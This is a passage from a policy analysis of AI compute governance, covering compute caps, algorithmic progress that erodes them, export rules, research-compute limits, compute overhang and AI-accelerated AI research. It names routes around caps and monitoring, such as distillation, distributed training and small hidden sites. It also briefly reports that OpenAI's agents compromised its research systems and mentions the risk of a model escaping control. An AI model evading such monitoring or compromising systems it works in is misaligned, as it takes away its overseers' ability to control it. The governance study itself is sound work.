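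The Institute for Progress opposes moratoria on data centres and wants Congress to make them easier to build, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. Barnett's analysis suggests a different concern, that some local limits could encourage companies to spread their chips over many small sites, where governments would find them harder to monitor or switch off. The Texas pause, for example, exempted small sites, and many of the local measures cap a site's electrical demand.

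The Institute for Progress and Barnett disagree more about how quickly society should adopt AI. The institute wants existing AI to spread faster, while Barnett lists dependence on AI as hard to reverse. Maintaining fallback capacity would ease this conflict, but hospitals and companies would have to give up some of the savings that led them to adopt AI.

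## Caps on the amount of compute

Any system for stopping dangerous training runs, such as the Compute Pause Button, needs a numerical limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model. This limit is hard to choose because the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap sets a maximum number of operations for one training run. A developer can obey it and still use much more compute overall, by running more experiments or by training many models just below the limit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes a broader version that gives each company or research group a budget for all its work, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. Regulators would have to apply one budget to a company and all its subsidiaries, or a developer could multiply its budget by founding more subsidiaries.

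A hardware cap limits the combined speed of an owner's chips. In Barnett's example, a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second allows five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. An owner can still complete a large run by taking longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips use a low-precision number format and run at half their top speed.

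Governments can also cap how fast a finished model runs. A system that works a hundred times faster can do a year's work in under four days, even without further training.

A cap forbids anything above it, while a threshold may do no more than trigger duties, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act does. A licensing requirement falls in between, because the developer may go ahead only with permission. If the authority always refuses permission, the licensing threshold works as a cap.

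### The main proposals

In 2023 the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Later proposals also allow revisions, but their starting caps differ by a factor of a thousand.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the compute that goes into a model's output. He also proposes limiting models in use to 10^20 operations per second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations per second. A cluster running at either speed would reach the corresponding total in just under four months.

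When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP, no one had used that much compute to train a model. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took half as much. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after that, they passed the cap around the end of 2025.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in declared and monitored facilities.

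By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models but would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. To stop developers from hiding operations in low-precision formats, the draft counts operations either as performed or as converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total. The authorities could exempt safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

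*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the figures in two further plans, the Compute Pause Button and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires reports, monitoring or a licence above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second for a model in use |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
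| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |

The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 comes mostly from different aims. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent superintelligence, and relies on licensing and strict liability for weaker systems. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so they chose a level they expect to be safe with current algorithms and left a margin for better ones.

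Arms control offers precedents for a limit below what countries already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. But AI models, unlike scrapped battleships, become cheaper to rebuild every year.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Suppose that algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap C allows as much capability as a cap of

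C × a^t

would allow today. To hold capability constant, regulators have to divide the cap by a^t instead, which means halving it every

12 × ln 2 / ln a

months. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap allows 27 times the effective compute after three years, and holding capability constant means halving the cap about every 7.6 months.

The standard estimate of threefold comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only the main phase of training, for models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are higher.

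| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | After three years, a fixed cap allows | To hold capability constant, the cap must halve every | A model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today fits under 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 paper | 27 times the effective compute | 7.6 months | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 216 times | 4.6 months | 3.5 years |
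| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1,000 times | 3.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | MIRI, expected for the next year | 8,000 times | 2.8 months | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, highest main estimate | 216,000 times | 2.0 months | 1.5 years |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on one capability scale using results from 38 tests. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the developer used the same methods and data, so the larger models show how much capability rises with compute alone. The researchers then attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods and data:

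yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Here 0.297 is the yearly rise in capability that compute doesn't explain, and 0.168 is the rise for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The estimated gain depends heavily on the model family. It is five times a year for the first Llama family, four for the second, and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is one to 50.

By the same figures, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year on this scale if training compute were held constant, compared with 0.55 for the best models without a freeze. So a worldwide freeze on the size of training runs might slow progress by only about half.

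Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of two to 50 times, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Developers may also train models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. As a check, the newsletter compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but does substantially better on a well-known knowledge test. The comparison suggests a gain of two to five times a year.

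The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, its author tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. This method measures how quickly others can match an existing model with little compute, which is the kind of progress that weakens a cap. But each trend line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that similar lines have sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. One reader commenting on the full text also considered the result an overestimate.

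A cap on compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The advantage exceeds 20,000 times when extrapolated to 10^23 operations. Some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new inventions may therefore be the growing benefit of one old invention as developers use more compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

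This is only slightly reassuring for anyone designing a cap. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. It thinks the more likely explanation is better data, which a cap on compute doesn't restrict.

### Ways around a cap on training

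*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes disagreement over whether a cap should count only the main training run or also later training and use. A narrower count makes it easier for developers to shift work to stages the cap doesn't cover.

A developer that has reached the training limit could still improve results by letting a reasoning model compute longer on each question, or by running many copies on one problem. Aguirre's speed limit restricts this, though 100,000 H100s is a generous allowance for one system. The MIRI draft mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models. It says that checking that a model isn't doing dangerous research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, the draft treated this as acceptable because existing models didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have appeared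 since, so that judgement needs to be reassessed.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for current models, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25. Regulators could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, and Aguirre's wording, which covers all compute that goes into an output, seems to allow this. But an inspector would have to find out where the training data came from, which is difficult if the teacher's weights are public.

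Distributed training splits one run among chips at many places. The run uses the same total compute, so it still breaks a cap on FLOP, but each site may look harmless. One site with 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 24 such sites could reach it in a month if they worked together without losing speed. Ordinary internet connections make such a run much slower, because the chips must constantly exchange data. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and bans research on training methods that would make small scattered sites more useful.

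### How much compute new methods need

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap strict enough to restrict their experiments might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. Barnett (2025) tests this idea against the historical record.

He listed 36 innovations used in the main training phase of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or of the earlier models that these two were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute of all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the chips. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

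Even a very strict cap would have disallowed only about half, whether it limited total operations to the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, or limited hardware to eight H100s, half the cluster size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The researchers who invented the Transformer used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

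A cap on hardware and a cap on total operations would block different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be tested without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have blocked it.

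If every innovation had been equally valuable and nobody had found substitutes, banning half of them would have halved the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale. A threefold yearly gain would have become 1.7-fold, and a tenfold gain 3.2-fold. The cap would still have needed to fall, but half as fast.

The study could err in either direction. Barnett undercounted the compute used, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and later large-scale tests took more compute. The study also omits closed companies' innovations. But researchers with little compute would have used it more sparingly, for example by abandoning weak ideas sooner. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount used was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps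 at that level might slow progress more than they would have in the past.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a team at the University of Chicago reached a different conclusion. After a literature review and some small experiments, the team found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors needed little compute to build it, but its advantage grows with scale, so under a tight cap they might not have learned how important it was. A cap may therefore delay the use of a discovery more than the discovery itself.

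### Falling caps, research limits and time gained

Lowering the cap would counter erosion. A yearly review like Miotti and Wasil's may be too slow, since a 20-fold gain between two meetings would turn a cap of 10^25 into the equivalent of 2 × 10^26. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a cap at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. If either vetoes the change, the old cap returns and continues to erode. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap automatically and requiring both countries' consent to stop the reductions.

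Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outside observers can mostly find data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides them, but struggle to find smaller ones. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a site of that size would take 28 hours to perform 10^24 operations and more than three years to perform 10^27. Aguirre's cap could therefore be lowered a long way before small hidden sites became the main problem, but under MIRI's cap they would be the main problem from the start. If caps kept being lowered, they would eventually cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable to monitor.

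MIRI's main answer is to restrict research. The draft would prohibit or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap fails without them. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

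Compute monitoring would do little to enforce the research ban. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 42 minutes. The draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed in research organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

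The legal basis for a ban is uncertain too. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if private researchers discovered it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. AI research would be a harder case, since much of the knowledge is already public and has many harmless uses.

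A more modest defence of caps is that they gain time even if they don't last. Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, freezing the size of training runs means the capability arrives in 6.3 years instead of 2.6. If they improve tenfold a year, it arrives in three years instead of 1.8, and if they improve 60-fold, the delay is less than six months. The delay is also shorter if spending on compute would have levelled off anyway, or if developers use chips that accumulated during the freeze to catch up once it ends.

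Aguirre expects his plan to gain time for large-scale regulation such as licensing. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. A freeze would gain that much time if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only about a third as much if they improve tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Over 20 years, even threefold yearly progress would multiply the effective compute allowed by a fixed cap by about 3.5 billion.

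## Limits on how fast compute grows

OpenAI was one of the first to suggest that the most advanced AI projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. It made the suggestion in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from early 2023. The company considered a gradual transition safer than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to adapt.

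In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested limiting capability instead. They wrote that the leading developers could agree to limit how much the best models improve each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Neither statement gave a number. By 2026 OpenAI preferred a threshold tied to safety, and in its *AI policy window* it asks governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

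### A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the forum LessWrong in spring 2023, proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. The figure came from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest permitted run would grow by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing 100-fold every decade. Training compute grew at about this rate before 2012, when neural networks became the main approach to AI.

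The post modeled its proposal on the 2°C climate target, which gave governments a common goal before they agreed on how to reach it. One commenter objected that the climate target limits total warming rather than warming per decade, so a fixed cap on compute would be the closer analogy.

Training compute was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year when the post appeared, and the latest estimate is 0.7. Over five years, the target would allow a tenfold increase, while the latest rate would produce a 3,000-fold increase.

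A growth limit also needs a starting level. The post starts from 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2022, so the ceiling in year Y is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

Under this formula, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until March 2029, six years after it did, and no developer could release a model the size of Grok 4 until the middle of 2035. The ceiling for the start of 2027 is 10^25 FLOP. If the schedule had instead started from Grok 4's level in July 2025, the ceiling for the same date would be about 10^27 FLOP. That is a hundred times higher, as large a difference as ten years of permitted growth would make.

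The author deliberately chose a date in the past. If the ceiling started from the largest model on the day of the agreement, developers who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling. At the present rate of growth, each year of stalling would give them two and a half extra years of permitted growth. But it is hard to win support for a ceiling far below existing models. A commenter pointed out that companies without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author replied that nuclear non-proliferation worked although some countries were allowed to keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries, unlike OpenAI, could threaten others with embargoes or war.

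### Better algorithms and the growth limit

Algorithmic progress weakens a rate limit just as it weakens a fixed cap. The table shows how long effective compute would take to reach 1,000 times today's level if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, if it grows 1.58-fold a year, and if a government freezes it.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | No limit | 1.58-fold a year | Frozen |
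|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

The rate limit causes at least half as much delay as a complete freeze and still lets developers train somewhat larger models every year. If algorithms improve quickly, neither rule causes much delay.

The post's own measure, the "effective training footprint", is stricter. It includes the compute of any earlier model that a new one builds on, and adds up the compute of all models combined into one system. If a major invention halves the compute needed for a given result, the footprint of models that use it doubles. If regulators corrected for all algorithmic progress in this way, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 15 years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the permitted number of operations would have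 to fall by almost half every year. The post leaves the choice of measure open, but correcting for algorithmic progress would make a mild limit very severe.

Commenters suggested a correction like the one economists make for inflation. A regulator would track the average score on a basket of tests and adjust the compute limit when scores rise too fast. One commenter noted that this would give developers an incentive to move into fields the basket doesn't cover.

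### The US Diffusion Framework

The closest thing to a legal growth schedule for AI compute was an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, during its last week in office. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

The framework sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had no quotas. Officials would normally refuse sales to China, Russia and other adversaries. Every other country, including Singapore, Israel and Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.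 An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, so each country could import about 50,000 of them. A country that gave the US government certain assurances could import up to twice as many.

Companies that met strict security standards could build more. Each approved company had its own limit in each country, and the limit rose every quarter until 2027.

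| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The limit grew eightfold in two years, or 2.8-fold a year, slightly faster than the world's installed compute has recently grown. The schedule would therefore have held back only companies that wanted to expand unusually fast. Transformer reports on a leaked draft that contained the same starting and final limits for companies. According to the draft, officials wanted these clusters to stay about 12 months behind the largest ones they expected anyone to build. The purpose was to keep the strongest models in the United States and allied countries, and no rule slowed growth there.

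The country allocations were also looser than they appear. Chips in approved companies' data centres didn't count towards them, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Three approved companies could have installed 960,000 H100s in a country with an allocation of 50,000. Companies from the United States and its allies could instead apply for approval to build in many countries at once. They could place up to 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. Because these limits were percentages, a company that doubled its compute at home could double it abroad too.

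The framework also contained a threshold that would have risen, without new legislation, whenever somebody published a strong enough model. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the framework required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But it exempted any model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model.

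None of this took effect in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, which it said would have stifled American innovation (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement (Eastland, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, 2026). The draft would have given fast approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and required talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*).

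The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule has no growth schedule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

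Nobody enforced the framework, so it provides no evidence about how a growth limit works in practice, but it does show that officials can write a quarterly schedule in a unit that covers different chips. BIS declined to set allocations after 2027 because security needs and the industry were changing too fast. The schedule didn't last past the first change of president, and the 0.2 target would have to last until 2050, through six more American presidential elections.

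### Limits on research compute

A government can also restrict the compute a company uses to develop stronger models without limiting the company's total compute. In its proposals for the United States, the AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest version, a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers and to leave any excess idle.

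Such a pause would take effect immediately and stop all large training runs. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate training data to use once the pause ended. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

A narrower pause is easier to get around. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had compromised its research systems, the company stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. But the compute "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

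The next step would be the minimum shares mentioned earlier, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. Both need safeguards:

- A customer could generate training data with a company's model and sell the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy data generated by AI outside the company, and not to train on their customers' data.
- Auditors can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, since most projects do both. They would instead check that the company publishes its results and nearly all its code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

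Publishing safety experiments may lead companies to leave out their best methods to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% only if the research produced more safety than capability.

The third approach is an absolute ceiling on the compute each company may use for internal research. A government could add a progressive tax below the ceiling, and a cap on single training runs in case a company disguised research as something else. The ceiling would guard against dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, while the tax would slow developments to which society can adapt gradually. Neither would do much about job losses from models that already exist. Those losses depend on how widely employers use the models, so a tax on the use of very capable models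 would address them more directly.

These rules affect the pace of research differently over time. The table assumes that a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, about OpenAI's recent rate, and that half of it goes to research before the rule starts.

| Rule | Research compute at the start (before the rule = 100) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
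| Temporary pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum shares that leave 5% for research | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Fixed ceiling at the old level | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ceiling that rises 1.58-fold a year | 100 | 158 | 251 |

Minimum shares cut research compute sharply at first, but it then grows as fast as before. It regains its old level after 20 months and stays 20 months behind where it would have been. If the published safety research also improves models as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the lag shrinks to 14 months. To keep growth at 1.58-fold a year, the government would have to cut the 5% share to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the shares as they measure the models' capabilities. An absolute ceiling hardly affects a company on the first day, but restricts it more each year relative to the compute it would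 otherwise have used.

A shortage of compute slows research more once AI systems do most of the work, because the company then has fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be useful today, but they all support a moderate trial now. Waiting is risky because a government may change its mind or notice the milestone too late.

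The organisation also sees a flaw in fixed shares, which add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. It argues that extra time is most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research.

### Compute overhang

Limits on research don't stop companies from buying chips, and revenue from customers would help pay for more. This can create a compute overhang, in which companies have installed enough compute to train much stronger models than exist, but a rule prevents them from using it that way. When the rule ends, developers could make several years' worth of progress at once. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that a ban on large training runs inevitably leads to such catch-up growth, and that this would be the most dangerous period.

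If a government freezes the size of training runs for two years while installed compute doubles every six months, the stock doubles four times, so developers have 16 times as much compute when the freeze ends. Algorithms may also have improved by then. The table assumes that they improve threefold a year and that developers use the same share of the stock as before.

| What happens to installed compute during a two-year freeze | Increase in compute | Increase in effective compute |
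|---|---|---|
| It doubles every six months | 16 times | 144 times |
| It grows 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently | 6.8 times | 61 times |
| Yearly chip deliveries stay at last year's total, and a fifth of the stock retires each year | 1.9 times | 17 times |
| Chip deliveries only replace retired chips | None | 9 times |

Without a freeze, training compute growing fivefold a year would have raised effective compute 225-fold over the same two years. So in these examples, the overhang makes the change sudden but doesn't make models stronger than they would otherwise have been by that date. If a developer needs three months for its first large run, a 16-fold increase that would normally take 21 months would happen in three.

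The two-year freeze therefore delays that level by only about six months, but it delays a model with twice today's compute by 22 months. Like the minimum shares, the freeze causes the longest delays at the levels where delay is least valuable.

The jump could be smaller in practice. If customers are using the new chips, a developer has to cut them off and lose their payments before it can train on those chips. Nobody knows whether a run 16 times larger than any before would work at the first attempt. Companies may also buy fewer chips if they can't use them for training. But if most demand for chips comes from running models, the stock of chips could grow almost as fast as before.

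The freeze may have been worthwhile even if a real jump followed it. In Gan's simulation, an early pause slightly lowers total risk despite the later rush, though this might not hold if hurried advances are more dangerous.

### Gloor's reply to the overhang objection

Supporters of fast progress sometimes cite the overhang as an argument against any limit. They say that if developers use all available compute now, none will be left for a sudden jump later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replies that this argument holds only if the most dangerous systems are still far away.

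He distinguishes two phases. During the "ramp-up", training runs grow because developers spend more money and each dollar buys more computation. In the second phase, the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to, so training runs grow only through better hardware and slow economic growth.

If transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in the second phase, faster progress today could make its arrival more gradual, because developers would already be spending as much as they could. If it arrives during the ramp-up, faster progress mainly makes it arrive sooner. A sudden jump would still be possible, because developers could still increase their spending many times over. An opponent of limits must either be confident that transformative AI won't arrive during the ramp-up, or show that the benefit of faster progress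 if it arrives later outweighs the danger if it arrives during the ramp-up. Gloor thinks such confidence is unjustified. He responds to the second argument that slowing down too late could be fatal, while slowing down too early might still be fine.

His argument has a gap, because a developer can use chips it already owns within weeks, while money for the largest expansions must first go into new factories that take years to build. A freeze that lets chips pile up therefore makes a faster jump possible, even during the ramp-up. The ramp-up may also be closer to its end than it was in 2023, since Epoch AI doubts that the industry can keep doubling its capital spending every year after 2027. Slowing down too early does no harm with regard to catastrophe, but it delays medical and economic benefits.

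Another argument against early limits is that safety research will be much more useful later, when researchers can study models that are almost dangerous. Gloor offers an example in support of this argument. If somebody had spent billions to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier, safety researchers would have had something useful to study much sooner. He accepts that the argument has some merit, but says people may not recognise the critical period when it comes. They also can't prolong it indefinitely, because algorithms keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute, so some of the time has to come from slowing down earlier. This partially defends rules that add most of their time at low capability levels, since a government may not be able to gain as much time later.

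### Limits that avoid a sudden jump

One way to avoid an overhang, a gap between the compute developers use and what they could use, is to let training compute grow slightly faster than hardware improves. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* reasons that AI is moving from a small share of the world's computing to a large one, and that before and after this transition AI compute can grow only as fast as computing in general. If a limit held AI to exactly that rate now, the gap would never close, and somebody could exploit it at any time. A slightly faster rate would close it slowly.

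The 0.2 target appears to fit this description. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while the target allows a doubling every 18 months. But the margin is small, since Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 1.58-fold for the target. At those rates, a tenfold gap would take about 40 years to close.

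The gap between installed compute and what the limit allows would close only if spending on chips had stopped growing, and it hasn't. Installed compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so under the target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the gap would widen by about 64% a year. To keep it from widening, the limit would have to allow growth of at least 2.6-fold a year. A threefold limit would meet that condition, but it would delay a thousandfold rise in effective compute by only seven months if algorithms also improve threefold a year.

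A rate limit gains much time only if chip supply is also limited. If deliveries only replaced retired chips, any remaining jump would come from better algorithms. Such a rule would affect everyone who uses AI chips, and chip factories would lose much of their business. A local moratorium on data centres doesn't have the same effect, because the chips go elsewhere. A less drastic option is to modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project recommends developing these modifications in advance for use in an international agreement.

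A government can also lift a limit gradually. Gloor imagines a ceiling that rises over time (a "moving bright line") and a commission of experts that could approve larger runs it considered safe and important. After the two-year freeze in the example, a ceiling that rose 1.58-fold a year would take six years to allow the 16-fold increase, while one that rose fivefold a year would take 21 months. New chips would keep arriving in both cases unless the government also restricted their supply.

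Gradual release works only while somebody can enforce it. The longer an agreement lasts, the more unused compute it may leave behind if it collapses. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" and expects the problem to be worse for international agreements, which could last for decades, than for American rules that might gain a year. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements, so that countries leaving one wouldn't have a large stock of chips ready for a race.

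## Waiting periods, capability thresholds and risk ceilings

A limit on compute delays AI progress less when algorithms improve faster, and AI systems now do part of the work of improving those algorithms. Some proposals would therefore temporarily bar the use of each new model in AI research. Others would stop development at a certain level of capability or risk, regardless of how much compute it took to get there.

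### How AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up AI research, so that the next model arrives sooner. It comes in degrees, and for years models have written code to filter training data and made calculations on chips more efficient. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

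At Anthropic, AI already does most of the programming. Its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Engineers there ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, by the count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But programming is only one part of research. Suppose it takes half of a researcher's time, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job becomes

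1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. This happens to be close to what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found at Anthropic. In November 2026 it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

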